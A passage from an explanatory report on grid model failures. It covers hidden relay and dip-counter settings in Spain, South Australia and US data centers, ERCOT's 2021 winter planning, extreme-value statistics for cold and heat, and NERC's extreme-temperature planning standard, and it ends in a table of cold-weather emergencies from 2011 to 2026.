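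Europe's official scale of incident severity would not have helped much, because it counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. According to a passage of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spain's voltage exceeded 110 percent of nominal for 16 seconds before collapsing, so by that measure there was no overvoltage violation.

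### South Australia and the seventh dip

Spain's grid operator knew what its rules required of each plant, but in South Australia in September 2016, the operator did not know that an important setting existed.

On September 28, a storm with tornadoes brought down transmission lines north of Adelaide. Faults on the lines caused six voltage dips within about two minutes. Wind turbines normally ride through a dip, staying connected while voltage recovers, and they did so in the models that turbine owners had supplied to the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). But the control software in many turbines also counted the dips. After a preset number within a short period, it disconnected the turbine or cut its output.

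Nine wind farms reduced their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds. Imports over the main link from the neighboring state of Victoria rose to replace the lost power, and the link overloaded and disconnected. All of South Australia lost power, about 850,000 customers. AEMO's final report in 2017 concluded that the state would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept producing.

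Testing a turbine with one dip, however deep, could not have revealed the counter, and years of ordinary operation could not have either, because dips usually come one at a time. Once the owners knew about the setting, they could change it fairly easily, and most soon raised it to allow more dips. The change would protect the state against a repeat of the same storm, but a longer series of faults could still exceed the new limit.

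### Data centers that leave the grid

The same kind of counter has since appeared on the demand side. Data centers have batteries that take over when the supply falters, and backup generators for longer interruptions. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States led to six voltage dips in 82 seconds, as automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line. Nearby data centers switched about 1,500 MW of demand to their own backup supplies.

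NERC's review found that some customers' power systems counted disturbances and, after three within a minute, left the grid until somebody reconnected them by hand. The fault was ordinary, and the utility's relays cleared it each time. The grid coped with the sudden surplus of power this time. But planners had no reason to expect one line fault to cause so large a loss of demand, because their models usually treated demand as staying connected when voltage recovers.

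As data centers grow, a single fault can cause a larger loss of load. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about such loads, which requires recipients to report back. Data center owners have good reasons to protect their computers from a poor supply, but many may buy similar equipment, which could disconnect their data centers from the grid in the same second.

In all three cases, the model of a component came from a rule, a supplier's submission or habit. Nobody had measured how the component behaved under the relevant stress, and on ordinary days it matched its model.

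### Testing models against equipment

Engineers validate a plant's model by comparing it with the plant. They can change the plant's target voltage slightly and measure how its reactive power responds, or they can wait for a grid disturbance, feed the recorded voltage into the model, and check whether the modeled output matches the recorded output. Either method might have exposed conventional plants in Spain that weren't absorbing enough reactive power, because that error was visible at normal voltages.

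Relay settings are harder to find this way. A plant that stays connected at 418 kV provides no direct evidence about what it will do at 425 kV. Operators can't safely test this by raising the voltage of a whole region, so engineers have to read the settings, test the relays separately and confirm that the relays measure voltage in the right place. For South Australia's turbines, engineers would also have needed to know that the software had a counter, or to test many sequences of voltage dips.

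If a model has matched a plant in 30 independent disturbances, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the model would fail in no more than about 10 percent of similar disturbances. But 30 shallow voltage dips provide very little evidence about six deep ones in a row. A grid also has many plants, and if each of 100 models has an independent 1 percent chance of a hidden error, the chance that all are right is only 37 percent. Errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because some Spanish plants seem to have used their manufacturers' default settings, according to Power Magazine.

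Validation also goes out of date. An owner may replace an inverter, or a manufacturer may update its software, without anyone updating the grid operator's model. The panel recommends verifying relay settings and investigating every unexpected disconnection during normal operation. The second recommendation is especially useful because a plant that disconnects too early on a quiet day tests the model without serious consequences, but somebody has to check whether other plants have the same setting.

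A more cautious verifier could use a range where measurements are missing. It could assume that an untested plant absorbs anywhere from none to all of the required reactive power, and that its relay may trip at any voltage above the highest one it is known to have survived. These assumptions would have allowed for much of what happened in Spain. To satisfy such a verifier, Red Eléctrica would have needed more reactors or more plants with proven voltage control. It would also have had a reason to test the other plants, since each successful test would narrow the range. Rooftop solar systems would still be a problem because there are too many to test individually. The operator would have to rely on samples and manufacturers' data, and the expert panel obtained such data from only two companies, which provided it voluntarily, according to pv magazine.

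## The 2021 Texas grid failure and a planning range that was too narrow

In February 2021, severe cold in Texas raised demand for electricity and disabled power plants at the same time, both by more than the grid operator had assumed in its worst case. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days in freezing weather. In Spain, by contrast, power plants behaved differently from their models on a mild day.

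The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for about 90 percent of the state. Three months before the storm, it published an assessment of whether the grid could get through the winter, so its planning range can be compared with what happened.

### How ERCOT assessed the coming winter

In its assessment for winter 2020–21, ERCOT (2020) compared the generation it expected to have with the demand it expected to meet. The calculation amounts to

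R = C − D − O − W

where C is the available capacity, D the peak demand, O the capacity of thermal plants (mainly gas, coal and nuclear) out of service, W any shortfall of wind power below its expected output, and R what remains for reserves.

ERCOT put C at 82,513 MW. It counted thermal plants at their full winter ratings, wind farms at 19 to 43 percent of their installed capacity, depending on the region, and batteries at zero. It also counted on 838 MW of imports, the average during its power emergencies in the winter of 2013–14. ERCOT based its expected peak demand of 57,699 MW on average weather for winter peaks from 2004 to 2018. This forecast was well below the record of 65,915 MW from January 2018. According to NERC's *Winter Reliability Assessment* for 2020–21, the expected peak had been 62,257 MW a year earlier.

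ERCOT then varied demand, outages and wind to produce four scenarios.

| MW | Expected peak | Expected peak, low wind | Extreme peak, typical outages | Extreme peak, extreme outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (C) | 82,513 | 82,513 | 82,513 | 82,513 |
| Demand (D) | 57,699 | 57,699 | 67,208 | 67,208 |
| Thermal outages (O) | 8,616 | 8,616 | 9,413 | 13,953 |
| Wind shortfall (W) | 0 | 5,279 | 0 | 0 |
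| Left for reserves (R) | 16,198 | 10,919 | 5,892 | 1,352 |

ERCOT based its extreme demand figure on the weather of the 2011 winter. For its low wind figure, it looked at the hours of the previous five winters when demand had most exceeded wind output, and chose a level that wind output fell below in only 5 percent of those hours.

ERCOT treated remaining capacity below 2,300 MW as a sign that it might have to declare an emergency, so its worst case implied some risk of an emergency, though not of a blackout. The public message was more reassuring. S&P Global Platts' *ERCOT expects sufficient resources for the coming winter and spring* (2020) quoted ERCOT's manager of resource adequacy, who believed there was enough generation under both normal and extreme conditions, and a market analyst who expected low prices because reserve margins were so large. NERC put ERCOT's margin at 49.8 percent,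 compared with a reference level of 13.8 percent. But that margin compares capacity with demand in normal weather and does not subtract plants that are out of service.

ERCOT tested low wind only with normal demand, so the table also lacks a column for low wind with extreme demand and extreme outages. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) gives a shortage of 3,927 MW for this combination. A verifier using ERCOT's own ranges as a nondeterministic model would have had to cover it, and would have rejected the plan. The check is easy because R falls whenever D, O or W rises, so the worst case always has all three at their upper limits.

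ERCOT did not present the assessment as a guarantee. It called the method deterministic and said the scenarios were not meant to indicate how likely each outcome was. But anyone deciding how much to spend on preparation would have wanted to know those likelihoods, and the word "extreme" suggests that a scenario is unlikely without specifying how unlikely.

### What happened from February 14 to 19

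The weather forecasts for the storm were good. ERCOT warned generators and transmission companies on February 8, a week before the worst of it. Freezing rain then iced up wind turbines, and gas supplies began to fall, but enough plants kept running to meet demand.

At 8 p.m. on February 14, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW. Temperatures kept falling, eventually to 6°F (−14°C) in Austin and 10°F (−12°C) in Houston, and plants failed faster. ERCOT declared an emergency at 12:15 a.m. on February 15 and ordered the first disconnections at 1:20 a.m. More plants then failed, and operators came within minutes of losing the entire Texas grid. By 7 p.m., they had disconnected 20,000 MW of demand, and they continued to disconnect customers for nearly three days.

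| | Expected | ERCOT's worst case | February 14 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 57,699 MW | 67,208 MW | 69,871 MW supplied; an estimated 76,819 MW without cuts |
| Generation unavailable | 8,616 MW | 13,953 MW | 34,000 MW on average for 54 hours |
| Demand disconnected | None | None | 20,000 MW at the peak |

The outage figures aren't fully comparable. ERCOT's worst case covers thermal plants, while the 34,000 MW also includes wind and solar farms, measured against their expected winter output. Adding ERCOT's allowance for low wind raises its worst case to 19,232 MW, still only about 57% of what was unavailable.

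Putting the February figures into ERCOT's formula suggests that the errors about demand and outages would each have caused blackouts alone, and that the error about outages was larger. If outages had stayed at the worst-case 13,953 MW but demand had reached 76,819 MW, the grid would have been short by about 8,300 MW. If demand had stayed at the worst-case level but 34,000 MW had been unavailable, it would have been short by about 18,700 MW. These estimates are rough because they mix an average with a peak, so they can't reproduce the 20,000 MW that operators disconnected.

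ERCOT's calculation also covered only a single peak hour. Peter Hartley, Elsie Hung and Kenneth Medlock found that the cold drove demand to the level of the hottest August days, but for much longer (Rice University, *February freeze analyzed one year later*, 2022). The duration matters because load shedding works best when utilities can rotate it, cutting off one neighborhood for an hour and then another. FERC and NERC found that utilities had difficulty rotating the cuts because they had to disconnect so much demand for so long.

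Imports could not have made up the difference. ERCOT's grid is connected to its neighbors' only by a few direct-current links, which can bring in slightly more than 1,000 MW. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Feb. 2021 Electricity Blackouts and Natural Gas Shortages in Texas* (2021), the neighboring grids were also in trouble and couldn't send emergency power. The same cold forced operators in the south central United States to disconnect 3,418 MW. They fared better than ERCOT largely because MISO could draw nearly 13,000 MW from milder regions to its east.

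### Why the death tolls differ

FERC and NERC report at least 210 deaths, most of them connected to the power cuts. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning while trying to keep warm, and medical conditions that the cold made worse. Click2Houston's *Timeline* (2022) gives 246 deaths. UT Austin Energy Institute's *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* gives at least 57 across 25 counties.

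Timing probably explains much of the spread in death tolls, since officials need months to review deaths and the lowest figure looks like an early count. The definitions also differ. Click2Houston's total covers all deaths from the harsh conditions, including car accidents, and some of those people would have died on icy roads even if the power had stayed on. But any count of individual deaths misses people whose doctors never connected the death with the cold. Comparing all deaths that week with the usual number would include them, though it would not separate deaths caused by the blackout from those caused by the weather.

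### Plants that froze within their stated limits

The investigators counted 4,124 incidents in which a generating unit shut down, lost output or failed to start. The incidents involved 1,045 units across Texas and the south central states, so the shares below cover more than ERCOT.

| Cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Freezing | 44.2% |
| Fuel problems | 31.4%, mostly a shortage of natural gas |
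| Mechanical or electrical faults | 21% |
| Other | about 3% |

The mechanical and electrical faults became more common as the temperature fell, so the cold probably contributed to many of them too. Of the units affected, 58 percent were gas-fired and 27 percent were wind farms. The rest were coal, solar, nuclear and other units. These percentages can't be converted directly into lost megawatts, because the incidents varied greatly in size and one unit could have several. But they do show that frozen wind turbines were not the only cause.

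Of the outages that freezing caused, 81 percent happened at temperatures *above* the unit's stated design temperature, the lowest outdoor temperature at which the unit is supposed to work. For example, an owner might state that a plant can run at 5°F, but the plant could fail at 15°F because a water-filled pipe to one of its pressure sensors freezes.

The 81 percent leaves out every unit that kept running, so it isn't a failure rate. It would also be high if temperatures seldom fell below the stated limits, because most freezing would then happen above them. It does show that the stated limits were a poor guide to which plants would run. Units that failed in this way had a combined capacity of about 63,000 MW across the affected region.

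A design temperature can mislead because wind carries heat away from pipes faster than still air at the same temperature, and rain or snow can make the cooling worse. FERC and NERC want owners to account for both when they state a limit. Freeze protection also needs upkeep, such as checking the electric heating cables that run along pipes. Texas required plants to have winterization plans but did not set minimum contents for the plans or a deadline for finishing the work, and 26 units in ERCOT had no plan. About 82 percent of the companies that had declared themselves ready for winter had at least one unit that shut down or lost output because of freezing.

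Modeling a wider range of temperatures would therefore not have been enough. If ERCOT had modeled 6°F in Austin but accepted the temperature limits that owners declared, many plants that froze would have kept running in the model, and a verifier using that model would have certified that they would supply power. As with Spain's voltage rules, the planner needs to know how a plant performs under stress, and a declared limit is weak evidence of that. FERC and NERC recommend that owners tell the grid operator what share of each unit's capacity the operator can rely on in the cold weather forecast for the unit's location.

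### Gas wells need power and power plants need gas

Gas production began to fall around February 7, a week before ERCOT disconnected customers. Equipment at wells froze, and some companies closed wells in advance to protect them. Plants that gather the gas and remove its impurities also stopped or slowed. By February 17, production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana had fallen to less than half of January's average.

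Less gas reached the pipelines just as households needed more for heating. Pipeline companies mostly build enough capacity for customers with firm contracts, which guarantee delivery, but many power plants had contracts without that guarantee. When supply ran short, those plants had weaker claims to the remaining gas. FERC and NERC found that the pipelines themselves often performed about as well as anyone could expect, but too little gas was entering them.

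The power cuts then added to the shortage. Gas wells, processing plants and compressors use electricity, and ERCOT's disconnections cut power to some of the gas facilities that supplied power plants. Those plants lost fuel and generated less, which forced more disconnections. The order of events shows that the cold started the decline in gas production and the power cuts made it worse.

A small calculation shows how much the loop can matter. Suppose the grid is short by S megawatts, and each megawatt that operators disconnect stops enough gas to shut down g megawatts of generation. Operators then have to disconnect

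S + gS + g²S + … = S / (1 − g)

as long as g is less than 1. With an initial shortage of 10,000 MW, a value of g = 0.2 raises the total to 12,500 MW and g = 0.5 raises it to 20,000 MW. If g reaches 1, disconnecting customers no longer closes the gap at all. These values are invented, and the real g would change from hour to hour and from one circuit to the next. But a utility can reduce it without building anything, by keeping gas facilities connected, provided it knows which circuits serve them. The investigators advise gas companies to check that utilities have listed their equipment as critical, and not to buy interruptible electricity for it.

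ERCOT's assessment listed individual generating units but no gas wells or processing plants. It allowed for some loss of fuel by adding outages that had occurred at units in north Texas on past cold days. The model therefore represented fuel shortages as a fixed amount, although in the real grid they could grow with each round of disconnections.

In 2011, the Imperial Irrigation District had no model of the Arizona power lines that mattered to it. In Texas, the equipment missing from the model belonged to a different industry, natural gas. NERC's standards for the power grid are mandatory, but gas producers operate almost entirely within one state and largely decide for themselves how to prepare for cold. A proof about the power grid would have needed an assumption about gas deliveries, and no organization was responsible for making that assumption true.

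### The chance of losing forty plants at once

On average, 34,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable for more than two days, as much as 25 nuclear reactors the size of ERCOT's largest would produce. Whether a planner thinks such a loss is possible depends heavily on how the planner's model relates one outage to another.

As an illustration, take a grid with 100 equal units, each out of service 5 percent of the time. If the outages are independent, the chance that 40 or more are out at a given moment is

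Σₖ₌₄₀¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 6 × 10⁻²⁶

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from 100. Checking all 2,160 hours of a 90-day winter raises the chance to no more than about 10⁻²². No planner would prepare for that.

Now add a common cause. In one winter out of a hundred, a cold spell takes out each unit with probability 45 percent. In the other winters nothing changes. During the cold spell, the number of units out averages 45, and the chance that it is at least 40 is about 87 percent. Over all winters, the chance of losing 40 or more units to such a cold spell is therefore

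0.01 × 0.87 ≈ 0.009

or nearly 1 percent per winter. The cold has increased the chance per winter by a factor of more than 10¹⁹.

The statistics a planner is likely to check would hardly change. If the planner records one peak hour each winter, and any cold spell covers that hour, a unit's average chance of being out rises only from 5 to 5.4 percent. The correlation between any two units is about 0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always fail together. That is too weak to detect from a few ordinary winters. Dividing the same capacity among 200 smaller units wouldn't help. It would slightly raise the chance of losing 40 percent of them, because the share out during the cold would stay closer to its average of 45 percent.

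### How ERCOT set its outage allowance

ERCOT based its outage allowances on past outages, not on a product of independent probabilities. It used outages recorded across the whole grid on weekday mornings from December to February in the three winters from 2017 to 2020. It took the average as the typical allowance. For the extreme case, it used the 95th percentile of forced outages, a level exceeded about 5 percent of the time in those records, and added the fuel-related losses in north Texas on the cold morning of January 17, 2018.

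Grid-wide outage totals already reflect any tendency of plants to fail together, so this method doesn't assume independence. But it can include only the common causes that occurred while ERCOT was recording. If a severe freeze comes in one winter out of a hundred, three winters of records have about a 97 percent chance of missing it. They would miss a one-in-ten-winters freeze 73 percent of the time. Even in an ordinary winter, outages may exceed the 95th percentile on several mornings.

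The extreme scenario also combined demand based on the weather of 2011 with outages from 2017 to 2020. In 2011, cold had put 29,700 MW of generation out of service in and around the Southwest and forced operators to disconnect customers. Cold had not forced any such disconnections from 2017 to 2020. Investigators of the 2011 event had recommended better protection against freezing, and it might have been reasonable to expect fewer outages if plant owners had followed that advice.

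A planner can avoid this mismatch by starting from a temperature T and deriving both quantities from it:

R(T) = C − D(T) − O(T)

As the temperature T falls, demand and outages O(T) rise together, so the scenario can't combine heating demand from a severe day with outages from a milder one. Estimating O(T) is the difficult part. The owners' stated limits would have made the estimate far too low, and the only other evidence is the record of earlier freezes, of which there were few.

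ERCOT later described the storm as a "one-in-100 event", according to S&P Global. Even if that is right, ERCOT's assessment had no scenario close to such an event. Argonne National Laboratory calls the failures during the storm extremely similar to those in the cold spells of 1989, 2011 and 2014.

ERCOT's November 2021 assessment for the following winter left the unplanned outages of February 15–28, 2021, out of its base analysis, which makes sense because that analysis was meant to represent a typical winter (ERCOT, 2021). Its most extreme scenario is harder to defend because it assumed a peak demand of 72,772 MW, about 4,000 MW less than the estimated demand during the February storm (S&P Global, 2021).

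## Weather records, return periods and a changing climate

ERCOT called the February 2021 storm a one-in-100 event. Three months before the storm, it had based its most extreme demand forecast on the weather of 2011, without estimating how often Texas should expect colder weather. Engineers have standard methods for estimating this, but they require long weather records and a fairly stable climate.

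### From a weather record to a design temperature

To choose a design temperature, an engineer can take the coldest temperature of each past winter at a site and fit a probability curve to those values. The engineer then picks a temperature that has, say, a 1 percent chance of occurring in any one winter. This is the 100-year return level, because the return period is one divided by the yearly chance. The winter after a 100-year freeze has the same 1 percent chance of being that cold as any other winter. Engineers use the same method to set the height of sea walls and the size of storm drains.

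The curve usually has to extend past the most extreme value in the record, so its form matters. Averages of many independent values tend toward a bell curve. The maxima of large blocks of values, if they settle into any stable pattern, follow the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. Under this distribution, the chance that a year's maximum is no higher than x is

G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

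wherever the square bracket is positive. The location μ sets where typical maxima lie, the scale σ sets how much they vary, and the shape ξ controls the tail. Setting G(x) equal to 1 − 1/T gives the T-year return level:

x_T = μ + (σ/ξ){[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}

Engineers measure cold as degrees below a fixed baseline temperature, so that the coldest hour of the winter has the largest value. The table shows an invented site with a baseline of 65°F, where μ is 40°F below the baseline and σ is 5°F.

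| Shape ξ | 10-year cold | 100-year cold | 1,000-year cold | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 16°F | 10°F | 6°F | 0°F |
| 0 | 14°F | 2°F | −10°F | No limit |
| 0.2 | 11°F | −13°F | −50°F | No limit |

A negative shape parameter limits how extreme values can be, and a positive one makes extreme values much more likely. The three curves' 10-year levels are within 5°F of each other, so an engineer could hardly distinguish the curves using a few decades of winter records, yet their 100-year levels differ by 23°F. An engineer would reject −50°F for Texas on physical grounds, but might not be able to rule it out from the data alone.

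### How little a short record contains

The chance of at least one T-year event in n years is 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ. A power plant that runs for 30 years therefore has a 26 percent chance of experiencing a 100-year event. A 50-year record has about a 61 percent chance of containing no 100-year event, so a planner who treats the worst year on record as the worst case will usually be too optimistic. The same record has about a 9 percent chance of containing two or more, which would make the event look much more common than it is.

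Fitting a curve makes better use of the data but still leaves wide uncertainty. In *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (2001), the statistician Stuart Coles fits a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to 65 years of annual maximum sea levels at Port Pirie in South Australia. His best estimate of the 100-year level is 4.69 meters, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.50 to 5.27 meters. The interval extends three times as far above the estimate as below it because the data can't exclude a heavy tail. A positive shape parameter means a heavy tail, and the interval for that parameter runs from about −0.24 to 0.14. Shorter records, such as the 21 years of data behind NERC's benchmark geomagnetic storm, leave more uncertainty.

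In a model-based guarantee, this curve would be part of the world model. A verifier could use the best estimate and certify that a 4.69-meter sea wall has a 1 percent chance of being too low in any given year. But Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a set of distributions, so engineers could include every curve that fits the data reasonably well. The wall would then have to be about 5.27 meters high to receive the same certificate.

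### How rare the 2021 cold was

The most direct study of the Texas cold is by Doss-Gollin, Farnham and colleagues (2021), in *How unprecedented was the February 2021 Texas cold snap?* They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that gives hourly temperatures since 1950 on a fine grid. Cold matters to the power system mainly where people live, so they calculated

D(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ × max(65 − Tᵢ(t), 0)

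where Tᵢ(t) is the temperature in °F in grid cell i at hour t, and wᵢ is that cell's share of the 2020 population in the area ERCOT's grid serves. The result approximates the heating that the average Texan of 2020 would have needed in the weather of any past hour. Using the same population for every year isolates the effect of the weather.

They averaged D over periods from one hour to four days, took the highest value of each winter and fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the winters before 2021. Leaving out 2021 kept the storm from affecting the estimate of how rare it was.

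The cold of December 1989 would have required substantially more heating than that of February 2021 over the worst six hours, and about the same or slightly more over two days. Storms in 1951, 1962 and 1983 would have required at least 90 percent as much heating as February 2021 over one and two days. Doss-Gollin and colleagues describe the 2011 storm, on which ERCOT based its extreme demand forecast, as "quite modest" by comparison.

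Across most of ERCOT's area, the cold had a local return period of under 50 years. The exception was a band from south-central to southeast Texas, which contains a substantial share of the population and of the gas-fired plants. The return period exceeded 100 years in some places, so ERCOT's "one-in-100" fits parts of Texas but not most of it.

A simple count shows how uncertain any statewide figure must be. If 1989 and 2021 are treated as two events of roughly equal severity in about 71 winters, the rate is one in 35 years, but with only two events the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 10 years to one in 290. The count also tends to overstate the rate, because the 2021 storm itself set the threshold. The fitted curves avoid that problem, but Doss-Gollin and colleagues caution that their return periods depend on the estimation method.

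*Texas arctic air outbreak weather recap* (2021), by the energy consultancy DNV, suggests that the 2021 storm covered more of the state than the storms of 1983 and 1989. The population weighting already accounts for this, and 1989 still comes out as bad or worse. According to Texas Climate News' *Texas could have foreseen 2021 cold-wave disaster, new study concludes* (2022), the cold also lasted longer than ever before in some places. But in Houston, DNV counts more than ten consecutive days with freezing temperatures in December 1983 and six in February 2021.

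A longer weather record would therefore have included comparable cold. If ERCOT had applied the December 1989 weather to Texas as it was in 2020, it would probably have forecast a peak close to its later estimate for February 2021, which was about 9,600 MW above its extreme forecast.

The old record would have helped less with power plant failures. In December 1989, the Texas grid had less than three hours of rolling blackouts, even though the cold was as severe as in 2021. Since then, the state's population has nearly doubled (Texas Climate News, 2022), and owners have replaced many of the plants. A planner who assumed that the plants of 2021 would cope as well as those of 1989 would have badly underestimated the failures. Estimating failures also requires different weights. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) uses ERA5 too, but also weights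 temperatures by the capacity of nearby wind, coal and gas plants and by local gas production.

### When past frequencies stop applying

All these estimates assume stationarity, meaning that an event of a given size is equally likely every year. That assumption fails in a changing climate, where a modest shift in average conditions can greatly change how often extremes occur.

Suppose the hottest temperature of each year follows a GEV distribution with a scale of 3°F and a shape of −0.2, and the whole distribution then shifts up by 3°F. The old 100-year temperature now has a yearly chance of about 7.4 percent, or one in 14 years. The chance that a plant meets it within 30 years rises from 26 to 90 percent. If the climate keeps changing during those 30 years, no single return period describes the risk. An engineer then has to combine the chance pₜ for each year into

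1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₃₀)

The evidence for such a shift is strong for heat. In its *Sixth Assessment Report* (2021), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that a hot extreme that occurred once in 10 years before industrialization now occurs about 2.8 times as often, and one that occurred once in 50 years about 4.8 times as often. Heavy rain has also become more frequent, though by less, over most land areas with good records, including central and eastern North America. There is a clear physical reason to expect this increase, because air can hold about 7 percent more water vapor for each degree Celsius of warming.

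The general trend for cold is in the other direction. Van Oldenborgh, Mitchell-Larson and colleagues found in *Cold Waves Are Getting Milder in the Northern Midlatitudes* (2019) that severe cold has become milder across North America and Europe. But Texas freezes also depend on natural influences, including the polar vortex, the jet stream, and El Niño and La Niña (The Texas Tribune, 2021). Winters vary so much that a trend in the worst freezes of one state is hard to detect.

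Some scientists think warming in the Arctic could make cold outbreaks farther south more frequent. The Arctic is warming faster than lower latitudes, which reduces the temperature difference that drives the jet stream. In *Evidence Linking Arctic Amplification to Extreme Weather in Mid-Latitudes* (2012), Francis and Vavrus argued that a weaker jet stream meanders more, letting polar air travel south. Barnes (2013) replied that the reported trends depended on how the researchers measured the meanders. Blackport and Screen (2020) later found that the jet stream had not continued to get wavier as the Arctic kept warming.

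Cohen, Agel and colleagues (2021) argued instead that Arctic changes make the polar vortex, high in the atmosphere, stretch more often, which favors severe cold in the United States. They suggested that this contributed to the Texas freeze. The case against the jet stream mechanism seems stronger at present, but it doesn't settle the argument about the vortex, so the dispute remains open.

Old weather records understate the danger of heat, but if cold extremes are becoming milder, they overstate the danger of cold, so a planner who relies on them for cold errs on the safe side. Even a planner who rejects the Arctic hypothesis has little reason to delete 1989 from the record, because nobody has shown that such cold can no longer occur. Peak heating demand will change too, and Doss-Gollin and colleagues expect population growth to affect it much more than climate change will. One state forecast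 puts that growth at 40 percent between 2020 and 2050.

### Whether to replace stationary methods

In *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008), Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argued that water managers should stop treating stationarity as their default assumption, because human activity had changed the climate too much. According to ScottMadden's *FERC Homes in on Transmission*, FERC later found that grid planners can't simply project past weather forward either.

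The simplest alternative is to let the location parameter change steadily:

μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t

A short record gives a poor estimate of the slope μ₁. Suppose that the coldest temperature of each winter is rising by 0.5°F per decade and varies with a standard deviation of 6°F, and that a planner has a 40-year record. A stationary model assumes no trend and fits the middle of the record, so its estimate for 30 years after the record ends is off by 2.5°F. A fitted straight line removes that error on average, but the uncertainty in its slope introduces a typical error of about 4°F for the same date. The planner would therefore do better with the stationary model, even though the trend is real.

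The result can be the opposite for heat. If each year's hottest temperature varies by only 2.5°F, the slope adds a typical error of about 1.7°F and removes the same 2.5°F. These numbers are invented, but they show why neither method is always better.

Serinaldi and Kilsby's general objection, in *Stationarity Is Undead* (2015), is that uncertainty dominates estimates of extremes and that a more complicated model is hard to justify without a well-understood physical cause for the trend. In *Predicting Nonstationary Flood Frequencies* (2017), Luke, Vrugt and colleagues fitted models to the first half of each of 1,250 records of annual peak river flow in the United States, then checked the predictions against the second half. Overall, the stationary model predicted better, and extending the trend was rarely the best choice. Where people had physically altered the river basin, it worked best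 to use the trend to update the estimate to the present but not to continue it into the future.

The test concerned rivers, and the cause of a heat trend is better understood than the causes of most flood trends. Climate models can also supply information that a straight line fitted to local data can't. The replies therefore give good reason not to fit trends automatically, but only weak support for using past temperatures alone to design equipment that must last 40 years.

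### The extreme temperatures that planners must study

In June 2023, FERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather*, known as Order No. 896, gave NERC 18 months to write a standard on long-term planning for extreme heat and cold. NERC wrote TPL-008-1, which covers 62 planning coordinators and 204 transmission planners in the United States.

NERC's standard *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* requires the planners in each weather zone to agree on one past heat event and one past cold event. They must choose from at least 40 years of data, ending no more than five years before the choice. At least once every five years, they must model their future grid in that weather, with demand, generation and power transfers adjusted for the temperature.

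The modeled grid must serve its customers without load shedding when everything is working, and it must meet the N-1 criterion. If it fails either test, the planners must produce a plan to correct the problem. They must also test the loss of two circuits that share towers, and a variation of each case with different demand, generation or transfers. If those tests show a risk of cascading, the planners need only evaluate and document possible actions.

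Planners have considerable freedom in choosing the event, which only has to be among the 20 most extreme in the record, measured by a three-day average of daily minimum or maximum temperatures. Over 40 years, events at least as extreme as the twentieth happen about every two years. FERC had warned against giving planners much discretion over the weather they test.

NERC's own recommendations are stricter. For Texas, its *ERO Enterprise Process for TPL-008-1 Benchmark Weather Event Development and Maintenance* (2024) recommends the December 1989 freeze, which Doss-Gollin and colleagues found at least as severe as the 2021 freeze, and a heat event from June and July 2012. NERC chose these events from the years 1980 to 2022, without using climate projections or giving recent years more weight. That approach is easier to defend for cold than for heat. According to Patel's *From Tail Risk to Design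 Baseline* (2026), planners and operators now treat heat as an assumed operating condition. When FERC approved the standard (2025), it said it expected NERC to add events based on future projections.

NERC also chose the events by temperature alone, leaving out freezing rain and periods of low wind, which can matter as much as the cold. FERC wanted planners to study power plants and lines failing together in extreme weather. NERC replied in its *Consideration of FERC Order 896 Directives* (2024) that the data behind the planning cases should already reflect such failures. If plant owners overstate how well their equipment handles cold, as many in Texas did before 2021, a planner could choose the right storm and still wrongly conclude that the grid is secure.

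The standard took effect on April 1, 2026 (ReliabilityFirst, *RF Compliance Program Update Letter*, 2026), but so far planners only have to agree on who does what. The duty to select events and build the planning cases begins in April 2028, and planners must complete the first studies by April 2030 (NERC, *Implementation Plan*, 2024). ERCOT intends to finish its first studies by December 2029 (Kang, *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, 2025).

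## Cold-weather emergencies from 2011 to 2026 and how planning was revised

After a freeze in December 1989 caused rolling blackouts in Texas, the state's utility commission advised power plants to protect their equipment against cold. Plants froze again in February 2011, and federal investigators gave much the same advice. In February 2021, plants froze again. A wrong model does limited harm if its users correct it after the first failure. These emergencies are a good test of whether users do so, because the same kind of failure recurred and investigators documented it each time.

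### Six emergencies in fifteen years

The outage figures for 2011 to 2021 come from FERC and NERC. They call the 2021 event the fourth time in ten years that cold endangered the US grid. The load shed column excludes customers who lost power because ice or falling trees broke local lines.

| Event | Unplanned outages | Load shed | Leading causes | Main advice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011, Texas and the Southwest | 29,700 MW | 4,000 MW in ERCOT, smaller cuts nearby | Frozen equipment | Winterize plants (voluntary) |
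| January 2014, Texas, central and eastern US | 19,500 MW | Under 300 MW | Frozen equipment, gas shortages | Review winter preparation and fuel supply |
| January 2018, south central US | 15,800 MW | None | Freezing, gas supply | Write a mandatory standard |
| February 2021, Texas and south central US | 65,622 MW | 23,418 MW | Freezing, gas supply | Require freeze protection, keep power on at gas facilities |
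| December 2022 (Elliott), eastern US | 90,500 MW | 5,400 MW | Mechanical faults, freezing, fuel | Tighten the standards, set rules for gas supply |
| January–February 2026 (Fern and Gianna), much of the US | Similar to January 2025, which peaked at 71,022 MW | None | Fossil-fuel plant outages, strained fuel supply | More gas infrastructure, better coordination and demand forecasts |

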